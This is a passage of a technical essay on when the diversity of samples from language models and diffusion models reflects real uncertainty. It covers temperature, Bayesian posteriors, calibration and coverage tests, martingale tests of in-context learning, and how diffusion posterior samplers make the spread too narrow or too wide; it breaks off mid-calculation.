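# When the diversity of a generative model's samples reflects real uncertainty, and when it does not

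## Samples, spread and two kinds of uncertainty

A generative model learns a probability distribution from many examples and draws from that distribution to produce new text, images or other data. The language models behind chatbots and the diffusion models behind most image generators both work this way. Because each output is a random draw, running a model several times on the same input can give different results. Researchers and engineers often treat the amount of difference between these results as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

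Suppose that a diffusion model restores one blurred hospital scan ten times. All ten restorations show the same large structures, but a small bright spot appears in only four. Suppose also that a language model answers one factual question ten times: whose servant is Launcelot Gobbo in Shakespeare? The question comes from *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026). Seven answers name Shylock, in several wordings, two name Bassanio and one names Jessica.

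Why the outputs differ determines whether we can conclude that the spot has a 40% chance of being real and "Shylock" a 70% chance of being right. Sample spread is how much a model's outputs differ when someone runs it repeatedly on the same input. Real uncertainty is how likely and how large errors are, given the information available, and only a comparison with the truth can establish it.

### How a language model draws an answer

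Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, describe the procedure as a loop. The model takes the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. The sampler draws one token with a pseudo-random number generator and appends it to the text, and the loop starts again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

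$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each sampled token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it. Once the text contains "Bassanio", the rest of the sentence has to fit Bassanio. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

Most differences between paths don't affect the facts stated. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, give the example of a question about the capital of Scotland. "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" differ only in wording, while "Glasgow" is a different answer. Some measures of disagreement therefore group the answers by meaning first. Semantic entropy, for example, is the entropy over those groups.

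Users can widen or narrow the spread with a setting, the temperature $\tau$, which divides the raw scores $z$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Three tokens with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, remove the least probable tokens before sampling.

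According to *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a work on tutoring software, temperature changes only how much the sampler explores, not the model's knowledge. Herbold and Lemmerich say that changing the temperature in effect creates a different language model. Both descriptions are fair, because the trained network stays the same while the distribution behind the samples changes. Lowering the temperature may raise the number of samples that answer "Shylock" from seven in ten to nine in ten without adding any information about Shakespeare.

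### How a diffusion model draws an image

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it gradually. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain the method as a pair of processes. The forward process corrupts training images until only noise remains. In the standard version, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) sets it out, each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

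$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\; x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\; \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise and $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much of it enters at step $t$.

A neural network then learns the reverse process. It receives a noisy image and predicts the noise in it, which amounts to estimating the "score" of the image. In this technical sense the score is the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$: the direction in which the image should change to become more probable. (It has nothing to do with the uncertainty scores discussed below.)

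The sampler starts from pure random noise and works backwards to an image, settling coarse structure before fine detail. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) writes each backward step as a sum of three terms: a rescaled copy of the current image, a shift along the score, and fresh noise. Two runs end in different images because the starting noise and the fresh noise differ. Some samplers leave out the fresh noise, so all the variety in their images comes from the starting noise.

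If the score were exact and the steps infinitely fine, the finished images would follow the data distribution exactly. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) starts from this known result. In practice, the network only approximates the score and the sampler takes a limited number of steps.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

On its own, a diffusion model of scans produces plausible scans of no patient in particular. To restore a given patient's scan it also needs the measurement. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of diffusion models for this kind of task, write the problem as

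$$y = Ax + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the unknown image, $A$ describes what the scanner does to it, $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise and $y$ is the recorded data. A fast MRI scan records only part of the data that a full scan would, so many different images can fit the same $y$.

The prior, $p(x)$, is how probable each image is before anyone looks at the measurement; the trained diffusion model supplies it. The likelihood, $p(y \mid x)$, is how probable the recorded data would be if $x$ were the true image; the physics of the scanner supplies that. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over possible true images once the measurement is in:

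$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

To see how much the prior can matter, suppose that one in ten comparable patients has the bright spot, and that the recorded data are three times as probable with the spot as without it. The posterior probability of a spot is then $0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9)$, or 25%, and an ideal sampler would draw it in a quarter of its restorations. A model whose training images contained the spot in half of all patients would give a probability of 75% from the same data. If the scanner had recorded nothing about that region, the posterior would equal the prior, 10% for one model and 50% for the other. The samples would still differ there, but this prior-driven variation would come from the model's learned assumptions and not from the evidence.

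Bayes' rule is convenient for a diffusion model because taking logarithms and gradients turns the product into a sum. The score of the posterior is then the score of the prior plus a correction that pulls the image towards the measurement. If the measurement noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the correction for a finished image is $A^\top (y - Ax)/\sigma^2$, which anyone who knows the scanner can calculate.

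Language models have no counterpart to this formula. The prompt corresponds to the measurement, but no equation links it to the true answer. The network maps the prompt directly to probabilities, and its weights mix assumptions with evidence. This is one reason imaging allows stricter tests of sample spread than text does.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric, from the Latin *alea* (the rolling of dice), and epistemic, from the Greek *episteme* (knowledge). Manchingal (2025) explains the difference with roulette in *Epistemic Deep Learning*. A player can know how often each number comes up in the long run but not where the ball will land next, and this uncertainty about the next spin is aleatoric. A player who must pick one of several wheels without knowing how each behaves also faces epistemic uncertainty, which more information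 could in principle reduce.

In machine learning, the practical way to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty is to ask whether more training data or a better model would reduce them. Epistemic uncertainty would shrink, while aleatoric uncertainty, such as that caused by noise in a scan or an ambiguous question, would remain. The Launcelot Gobbo question involves both. Gobbo leaves Shylock's service for Bassanio's in the second act, so "Shylock" and "Bassanio" are both defensible answers, and more training would not reduce them to one. "Jessica", the name of Shylock's daughter, is a mistake that a model better trained on the play would make less often.

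The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how someone sets up the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss counts as chance, yet a person who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that otherwise counts as irreducible. For example, scans of a million other patients might not settle what the bright spot is, but a second, slower scan of this patient probably would. The training-data test therefore classes the uncertainty as aleatoric, while Qiu and colleagues class uncertainty from information the scanner failed to record as epistemic. Because the labels are disputed in this way, it helps when reading samples to ask whether a better measurement or a clearer question would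 reduce the uncertainty, or whether a better model would.

### Checking a score against the truth

The spread of a model's samples describes the model's own distribution, which may be wrong. Suppose a model's restorations of an image give one pixel an average brightness of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. If the model's distribution were correct, the expected squared error of guessing 100 would be the variance, 25. But if the true brightness in such cases averages 120, with the same standard deviation, the expected squared error is $25 + 20^2 = 425$, and the samples alone would not reveal the difference. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes the general point that a model's uncertainty, its performance and the variability of the data are separate quantities, and that judging whether to trust a model requires an outside source of truth.

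One comparison with the truth is seldom enough to test a probability. The spot is either there or not, and neither outcome confirms or refutes a figure of 40%. A tester needs many cases with known answers and a number to check in each. For language models, a simple choice is the share of samples that give the most common answer, which is 0.7 in the Gobbo example. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) study this score, usually called self-consistency, in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*.

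Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so about 70% of the answers that receive 0.7 are correct. Testers often summarise miscalibration as expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

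Either property can hold without the other. In this table of invented scores, two of the four answers are correct.

| | Correct? | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | yes | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Answer 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Answer 3 | no | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Answer 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| **Average score** | | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| **Share correct** | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

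Score P is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Score Q ranks the answers perfectly, but its values imply that 95% of them are right when only half are. Lamb and colleagues make the same argument with two answers. Q's fault is less serious because an engineer with enough known answers can map its values to lower ones while keeping their order. No rescaling can produce a ranking from P.

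*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports this mismatch in a comparison of uncertainty scores on questions about medical images. A score based on the probability of the chosen answer label was among the best at discrimination on 11 of 12 models, but on several of them it was also among the worst calibrated. Poor calibration doesn't matter to a hospital that sends the most doubtful tenth of its cases to a specialist, because it needs only the ranking, but a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 5% needs the risk estimate to be accurate.

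Self-consistency computed from ten samples can only change in steps of 0.1. Partly for that reason, Del and colleagues evaluate it by AUROC and do not assess its calibration.

Image restorations also need a measure of coverage, because their errors are a matter of degree. Coverage is how often a region or set meant to contain the truth with a given probability actually contains it. A tester might take many restorations of each scan, note the range that holds the middle 90% of the values for every pixel, and count how often the true value falls inside. The spread is too narrow if this happens 60% of the time and too wide if it happens 99% of the time. Coverage has to be judged together with the width of the ranges, because a range from black to white always contains the true value. Conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds from cases with known answers, aims directly at a chosen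 coverage.

### Where the spread comes from

The sampler can change the spread even when the model and the measurement stay fixed. Qiu and colleagues ran several restoration methods 50 times each on the same simulated CT measurement, all with the same trained diffusion model as prior. Two of the methods were almost equally accurate, at 31.5 and 31.3 decibels on a standard scale of image quality. But on a measure of mismatch between the samples and the posterior, where lower is better, one scored about 2,212 and the other 84. Across their experiments, some methods produced samples with roughly the same spread as the posterior, while others produced nearly identical images. A radiologist shown only the ten restorations cannot tell which kind of method produced them.

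Text has its own additional sources of variation. The answers can change with the wording of the prompt and with the computer that runs the model. Hydari and Iqbal list batching of requests and small numerical differences among the computer-related causes, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that such variation persists at temperature zero.

When one answer in ten is "Jessica", the model may lack the relevant knowledge, or the sampler may have picked a token to which the model gave very low probability. The two "Bassanio" answers may reflect ambiguity in the question or the model's habit of naming a prominent character from the play. A vote count combines all these causes, so we still need to work out how much of the spread comes from missing evidence, how much from missing knowledge, and how much from the model's habits or its sampler.

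## When the spread of samples equals the uncertainty

If a model samples from the true posterior, the spread of its samples equals the real uncertainty. Among patients who could have produced the same data $y$, the true images $x$ follow the posterior $p(x \mid y)$, and an exact sampler draws from the same distribution. Ten restorations and the true image are therefore eleven independent draws from one distribution, and no statistical test could identify the true image better than chance.

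### The rank of the truth

If those eleven images are sorted by the brightness of one pixel, the truth is equally likely to take any of the eleven places. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, prove the general result for any single number computed from an image, such as the width of a spot. Among $L$ exact posterior samples, the count that fall below the truth takes each of the values $0, 1, \dots, L$ with probability $1/(L+1)$.

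Calibration follows from this. With ten samples, the truth lies below all of them one time in eleven and above all of them equally often, so the range from the lowest sample to the highest contains it nine times in eleven, or 82% of the time. The average squared difference between a sample and the truth also equals the average squared difference between two samples. If an exact sampler draws a bright spot in 40% of a very large number of restorations, 40% of patients with the same data have the spot.

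Talts and colleagues use the result to test software. The tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates a measurement of it, runs the sampler on that measurement, and records the true value's rank among the samples. After many repetitions, the histogram of ranks should be flat. If the samples spread too little, the true value falls outside them too often and the ranks pile up at both ends. If they spread too much, the ranks pile up in the middle. Samples that are too bright or too dark tilt the histogram to one side.

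This test checks only the computation, because the truths come from the model's own prior. A sampler with a badly wrong prior can still produce a flat histogram. In *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024) call a Bayesian model's probabilities exact "in a self-referential manner" and check them on a set of real test images.

So the argument holds only if the prior and the measurement model are right, the sampler is exact and there are enough samples. If the prior doesn't match the patient's population, it distorts the probabilities, as it did for the bright spot.

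As an example of a wrong measurement model, suppose a scanner measures an unknown brightness with mean 0 and variance 1, and adds noise. A model that assumes a noise variance of 1 gives the brightness a posterior variance of 0.5. If the noise variance is really 4, the squared error of its posterior mean averages 1.25, and its 90% intervals contain the true brightness only 70% of the time.

An inexact sampler can make the spread of samples differ from the real uncertainty even when the prior and the measurement model are both correct, as the CT comparison by Qiu and colleagues showed. A small set of samples also gives only a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If the posterior probability of a spot is 40%, and ten restorations are drawn exactly from the posterior, the spot will appear in two to six of them about 90% of the time.

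### The null space

The data cannot reveal some errors in the prior. Suppose a camera records only the average of two neighbouring pixels. It gives the same reading of 100 for the pair (100, 100) and for the pair (140, 60). Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount never changes the reading. Such changes form the null space of the measurement. In the notation $y = Ax + \varepsilon$, the null space contains every image $n$ for which $An = 0$. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) splits each image into a part that the data can determine stably and a null part that needs prior information.

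Bayes' rule shows how much work the prior does there. The images $x$ and $x + n$ produce the same data, so they have the same likelihood, and the likelihood cancels when we compare them:

$$\frac{p(x+n \mid y)}{p(x \mid y)} = \frac{p(y \mid x+n)\,p(x+n)}{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)} = \frac{p(x+n)}{p(x)}$$

Once the visible part of the image is fixed, all the remaining spread in the samples comes from the prior. A model can still infer something about the null part if the prior links it to the visible part, but the strength of that link is an assumption.

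The smallest example has two pixels, with brightness scaled so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The scanner records the left pixel $x_1$ without noise and does not record the right pixel $x_2$. A model assumes that the two are jointly normal with correlation 0.9. Its posterior for the right pixel has mean $0.9\,x_1$ and variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so the standard deviation is 0.44 and the 90% interval is $0.9\,x_1 \pm 0.72$.

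Now suppose the pixels are in fact unrelated. The gap between the right pixel and the model's estimate, $x_2 - 0.9\,x_1$, has variance $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$ and a standard deviation of 1.35. It stays within 0.72 only about 41% of the time. The interval misses most often when the left pixel is far from its mean. For $x_1 = 2$, the interval runs from 1.08 to 2.52 and contains the right pixel's actual value 13% of the time.

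Neither the measurements nor the samples reveal the mistake. The left pixel has the same distribution whether the correlation is 0.9 or 0, so more recordings of it would not help. Every sample matches the recorded value exactly, and the samples lie close together. The wrong noise level in the earlier example is easier to detect, because the recorded data would have a variance of 5, while the model predicts 2.

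The opposite mistake is even harder to notice. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the model assumes 0, it ignores the left pixel $x_1$ and always gives the interval $\pm 1.64$. Averaged over all cases, this interval contains the truth 90% of the time, but its coverage is almost 100% when $x_1$ is average and only 36% when $x_1 = 2$. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) points out that many distributions have correct average coverage, including a prior that ignores the measurement. A true posterior has correct coverage for each measurement, but datasets usually contain only one truth per measurement, so testers cannot check this directly.

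Real scanners also record some details so weakly that noise hides them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) proves that a restoration method whose images are realistic and fit the data can add a false detail only if that detail is almost invisible in the measurements. The paper reproduces brain scans from a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method for faster MRI. The method's images looked slightly better than the standard ones, but they contained new marks in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations confirmed there were no lesions.

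Iagaru and colleagues warn against reading the pixel-by-pixel variance of restorations as a map of such errors, because a model that departs from the true distribution of images may assign high confidence to a false detail. They propose computing the largest distance between two realistic images that both fit the data. In the two-pixel case this distance would be large, since almost any value of the right-hand pixel fits the data. The method doesn't require probabilities, but someone still has to decide which images count as realistic.

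### Variation within one model and between models

An engineer who did not know the correlation between the two pixels ought to include that doubt in the uncertainty. The law of total variance shows how. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_2 \mid x_1) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(x_2 \mid x_1, \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid x_1, \theta]\big)$$

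The averages are over all parameter values, weighted by their probability given the training data. The first term of the sum is the average variance within a model, and the second is the disagreement between the models' predictions.

Suppose the training data fit correlations of 0.9 and 0 equally well, and the left pixel is 2. The model with correlation 0.9 predicts 1.8 with variance 0.19, and the other predicts 0 with variance 1. The average variance within a model is 0.595 and the variance between the two predictions is 0.81, for a total of 1.405. But an engineer who trained only the model with correlation 0.9 would see a variance of 0.19 however many samples they drew, because samples from a model with fixed parameters don't include the disagreement between models. Training an ensemble is one way to recover some of it.

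### A network that already averages

A serious objection to this argument is that a single network with fixed weights can represent uncertainty about which of many situations it is in, if its training included many of them.

Half the coins in a bag land heads 80% of the time, and the other half 20%. A network trains on sequences of tosses, each sequence from one randomly chosen coin, and predicts the next toss. After one head, the probability that the coin is the 80% kind is 0.8, so the probability of another head is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The network can learn this number without being given Bayes' rule, because 68% of the training sequences that begin with a head continue with a head, and a prediction of 0.68 gives the lowest average log loss, the standard penalty in training language models.

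Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, give the general argument. If each training example comes from a randomly drawn task $t$, the lowest possible loss belongs to the Bayesian predictive distribution, which averages over the tasks that fit the data $D$ seen so far:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D)\, dt$$

Müller and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial datasets for which they knew the exact answer. For Gaussian processes, a family of random curves, the networks' predictions and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a pretrained transformer with the exact Bayesian solution of another statistical problem and reports a similarly close match.

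The spread of such a network's samples includes uncertainty about the task. In the coin example, with heads counted as 1, the samples have a total variance of $0.68 \times 0.32 = 0.218$, of which 0.160 comes from the tossing and 0.058 from not knowing the coin.

However, the network averages only over tasks like those in its training. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer on eight regression tasks drawn from a much larger population. The prior they recovered from it matched the eight tasks, not the population. Similarly, a model trained only on pixels with a correlation of 0.9 would have no basis for giving any weight to a correlation of 0. The argument also assumes unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training. Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether their method works for large language models.

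A coin known to land heads 68% of the time would give the same mix of next tosses as the unknown coin from the bag, although more data would improve predictions only for the unknown one. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that samples of one next step cannot separate these cases, but longer sampled sequences can. If the network generates long runs of tosses, with each toss conditioned on those before it, the known coin gives about 68% heads in every run. The unknown coin gives about 80% heads in four-fifths of the runs and about 20% in the rest.

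Aswadi and colleagues used such runs to recover what a small transformer had inferred about a coin. After the transformer had seen 32 tosses with five heads, the frequencies in its generated runs closely matched the exact posterior. The method works only if the network handles its own output consistently.

### The martingale tests

Falck and colleagues tested language models for this consistency. Their test relies on the martingale property, which means that data a model has generated itself should not change its predictions on average, because they contain no new information about the world. In the coin example, the network predicts a head with probability 0.68 after one head. Its prediction should rise to 0.765 if it then generates another head and fall to 0.5 if it generates a tail. The average is $0.68 \times 0.765 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.68$, the same as before. Every Bayesian model of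 data whose order does not matter has this property.

Falck and colleagues tested in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They used models released between 2020 and 2023, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT. They gave each model a series of random outcomes, had it continue the series many times, and compared the continuations with those of a standard Bayesian model. They kept the continuations fairly short because even a rare lapse becomes likely over a long sequence.

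With 50 coin-like outcomes in the prompt, most models stayed within the expected range over 25 further outcomes, though GPT-4 often did not. The models left that range more often over 100 further outcomes. When the prompt contained numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than it should have as the number of examples grew. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

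Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, since reordering the examples in a prompt changes their predictions. They measured how many more bits per outcome a model needs than the ideal Bayesian predictor. After 256 examples of a two-way outcome, the excess was 0.020 bits for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 for a 14-billion-parameter one. With that many examples, copying the observed frequencies would do about as well, so the results for short prompts are more informative. After four examples, the models' predictions, averaged over orderings, were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies.

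This answers part of the objection. An error of a few hundredths of a bit is tolerable to someone who needs only the probability of the next outcome. But separating lack of knowledge from chance requires the longer sequences, where Falck and colleagues found the most trouble with coin-like data.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in transformers trained specifically for decisions under uncertainty. The transformers chose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. In theory, such training leads to Thompson sampling, which draws one possible state of the world from the posterior and takes the best action for it. The transformers often performed about as well as Thompson sampling, but their action probabilities changed when Chen and colleagues rearranged the past results without altering the evidence. The versions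 that could generate their own rewards also failed the martingale test. Good decisions are therefore weak evidence that a model samples from a posterior.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B write a long list of answers to one question, each conditioned on the answers before it. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt removed much of the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model for consistency.

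But consistency did not guarantee better probabilities. Compared with asking the question directly, starting from five sampled answers lowered the expected calibration error from 0.246 to 0.128 on a test of general knowledge, but raised it from 0.107 to 0.197 on a test of common sense. Kim and colleagues explain that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not ensure calibration. For example, the two-pixel model follows Bayes' rule perfectly, so it would pass any martingale test, but its 90% intervals contain the truth only 41% of the time.

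## How image samplers make the spread too narrow or too wide

An exact sampler needs the score of the posterior at every noise level, from pure noise down to the finished image. Practical samplers replace part of that score with an approximation, which can make the spread of their samples too narrow or too wide.

### The likelihood of a noisy image

The scanner measured a clean image $x_0$, but a diffusion sampler spends most of its run on noisy images $x_t$. Together, the first $t$ noising steps give

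$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean image to almost 0 for pure noise. For these noisy images too, the posterior score is the prior score plus a correction from the measurement $y$:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

The correction is easy to calculate for a finished image, but for a noisy one the likelihood is an average over every clean image that could lie under the noise:

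$$p(y \mid x_t) = \int p(y \mid x_0)\, p(x_0 \mid x_t)\, dx_0$$

The denoising distribution $p(x_0 \mid x_t)$ is broad early in the run and often has several peaks, or modes. Each draw from it requires a separate run of the diffusion model from step $t$ to the end. A sampler would need many such draws at every step, which takes too much computation for images.

The mean of the denoising distribution is much cheaper. A result known as Tweedie's formula calculates it from the prior score:

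$$m(x_t) = \frac{x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The derivative of the score gives the covariance $C(x_t)$ in a similar way, at a higher cost.

### Replacing the denoising distribution

The best-known shortcut is diffusion posterior sampling, or DPS, which Chung and colleagues published in 2023. It replaces the whole denoising distribution with a single point at its mean. For Gaussian measurement noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the likelihood becomes

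$$p(y \mid x_t) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(y;\; A\,m(x_t),\; \sigma^2 I\big)$$

Other methods use a Gaussian with the same mean and some covariance $\Sigma_t$:

$$p(y \mid x_t) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(y;\; A\,m(x_t),\; \sigma^2 I + A\,\Sigma_t A^\top\big)$$

Among the samplers that use the Gaussian formula, ΠGDM sets $\Sigma_t$ to a single chosen variance for each noise level, and TMPD sets it to the covariance $C(x_t)$ itself. The formula works only for linear measurements with Gaussian noise, while DPS works for almost any measurement.

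DPS discards all information about how uncertain the clean image still is. The Gaussian methods estimate the width of the distribution over clean images but don't capture its shape. For example, if a bright spot is either present or absent, the Gaussian has a single peak between the two possibilities, at an image with a half-bright spot, which no patient has.

A single pixel shows what DPS loses. Suppose its brightness has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the scanner records it with noise of variance 0.1. The exact posterior variance is $0.1/1.1$, or 0.091. At the start of the run, the exact correction divides the gap between the recorded and predicted values by 1.1, because the clean value is still uncertain by a variance of 1. DPS divides the gap by 0.1, so it pulls the sample towards the measurement eleven times too hard. If the steps are very small, the variance of the finished samples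 is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2/\sigma^2}\right) = 0.05$$

The samples are centred almost exactly on the recorded value, and their 90% range contains the true brightness only about 76% of the time. TMPD is exact in this case because a Gaussian prior gives a Gaussian denoising distribution.

### The guidance weight

In practice, DPS does not keep the factor $1/\sigma^2$ that the noise level implies. Chung and colleagues replaced it with an adjustable guidance weight $\zeta$ divided by the size of the mismatch, so the correction becomes

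$$-\frac{\zeta}{\lVert y - A\,m(x_t)\rVert}\; \nabla \lVert y - A\,m(x_t)\rVert^2$$

Users tune $\zeta$ for each problem. A high value favours the measurement and a low value favours the prior.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, show how strongly this choice affects the spread. In one of their tests, the prior has two modes, a smaller one around −1.7 and a larger one around 2.3, and its overall standard deviation is 1.9. The measurement is 0.3, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The exact posterior has one mode and a standard deviation of about 0.19.

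With $\zeta = 0.01$, the samples were indistinguishable from samples of the prior. Values around 0.1 came closest to the right answer, though the samples were biased towards the larger prior mode. Above 0.2, the samples were in the right place but varied too little. The network, the prior and the measurement were the same throughout, so an engineer who chooses $\zeta$ by how the images look is also setting their apparent uncertainty.

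No fixed $\zeta$ can be right throughout a run, because the width of the denoising distribution changes as the noise falls.

### A reference posterior at every step

Comparing only the finished images would not show where a sampler went wrong. Burns and Fridovich-Keil therefore built a reference for every noise level. They take $N$ examples $x^{(i)}$ from the prior and treat them as the only possible images. The posterior for noisy images then has an exact formula:

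$$p(x_t \mid y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\; \mathcal{N}\big(x_t;\; \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)},\; (1-\bar\alpha_t) I\big)$$

The weight $v_i$ is proportional to $p(y \mid x^{(i)})$, the probability of the recorded data if example $i$ were the truth, and the weights add up to 1. The formula also works for nonlinear measurements. At a fixed noise level, its error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. It needs more and more examples as the noise approaches zero, so it is better for diagnosing samplers than for producing new images.

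The tests use a single unknown number in place of an image. The samplers receive the exact prior score, so any error must come from the approximate likelihood or the finite number of steps rather than from a badly trained network. Burns and Fridovich-Keil found that DPS often had the wrong mean and variance at intermediate steps, even when its finished samples were right. The Gaussian methods tended to overestimate the posterior's spread when the prior had several modes.

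Errors at intermediate steps make the result sensitive to when the sampler stops. They can also lead the sampler through noisy images that rarely occurred in training, where a learned score is unreliable. Burns and Fridovich-Keil expect the errors to grow when a network has to learn the score, but they did not test this.

### Samples that agree for the wrong reason

An early push towards one mode can make samples agree even when the evidence is evenly divided. Suppose a detector records the square of a signal, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, and the signal is either −0.7 or 1.3 with equal probability. The detector reads 1.09. Without noise, the two signals would give readings of 0.49 and 1.69, which are both 0.6 away from 1.09, so each signal has a posterior probability of 50%.

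At the start of the run $x_t$ is pure noise, and the mean of the denoising distribution is the average of the two values, 0.3. The exact correction is zero, since the measurement is equally likely under both values, but DPS compares the reading with the square of the mean, which is only 0.09. The quickest way to raise the square is to increase the mean, so DPS pushes every sample towards 1.3. As a sample approaches that value, the denoising distribution narrows around it and the probability of the other value falls towards zero.

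With an exact prior score and very small steps, about 98% of DPS runs end at 1.3. Ten DPS samples would therefore all agree about 80% of the time, while ten exact samples would all agree only once in 512 attempts. Anyone who took this agreement as confidence would be nearly certain of the signal's sign, although the measurement contains no information about it.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil ran a test with the same detector, noise and reading, but three more possible signals. The exact posterior assigns a probability of about 49% to each of −0.7 and 1.3. DPS with the original factor $1/\sigma^2$ found only one of the two, and tuning $\zeta$ made the result worse.

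In another of their tests, the reading was 6.25 and only one of five possible signals, 2.5, fitted it. The prior mean was about −0.5, so DPS first pushed samples towards −2.5, which also squares to 6.25 but which the prior ruled out. DPS mostly produced values that did not fit the reading. It rarely produced 2.5, and never did when $\zeta$ was above 0.13.

### A prior with several modes is enough

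Burns and Fridovich-Keil show that such failures can occur without nonlinear measurements or posteriors with several modes, the causes researchers often cite. In three of their tests, the measurement was linear and precise enough to leave a posterior with one mode, yet both Gaussian methods also produced samples from prior modes that the measurement ruled out.

A calculation for TMPD shows how this happens. Suppose a feature of a scan equals 1 if a lesion is present and −1 if not, and 5% of patients have a lesion. The scanner records the feature directly, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2, and reads exactly 1. This reading is so improbable without a lesion that the posterior probability of a lesion is almost 100%, despite the low prior.

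The denoising mean starts at −0.9, close to "no lesion". For this measurement, the correction from TMPD shifts the mean by

$$\frac{C\,(y-m)}{\sigma^2 + C}$$

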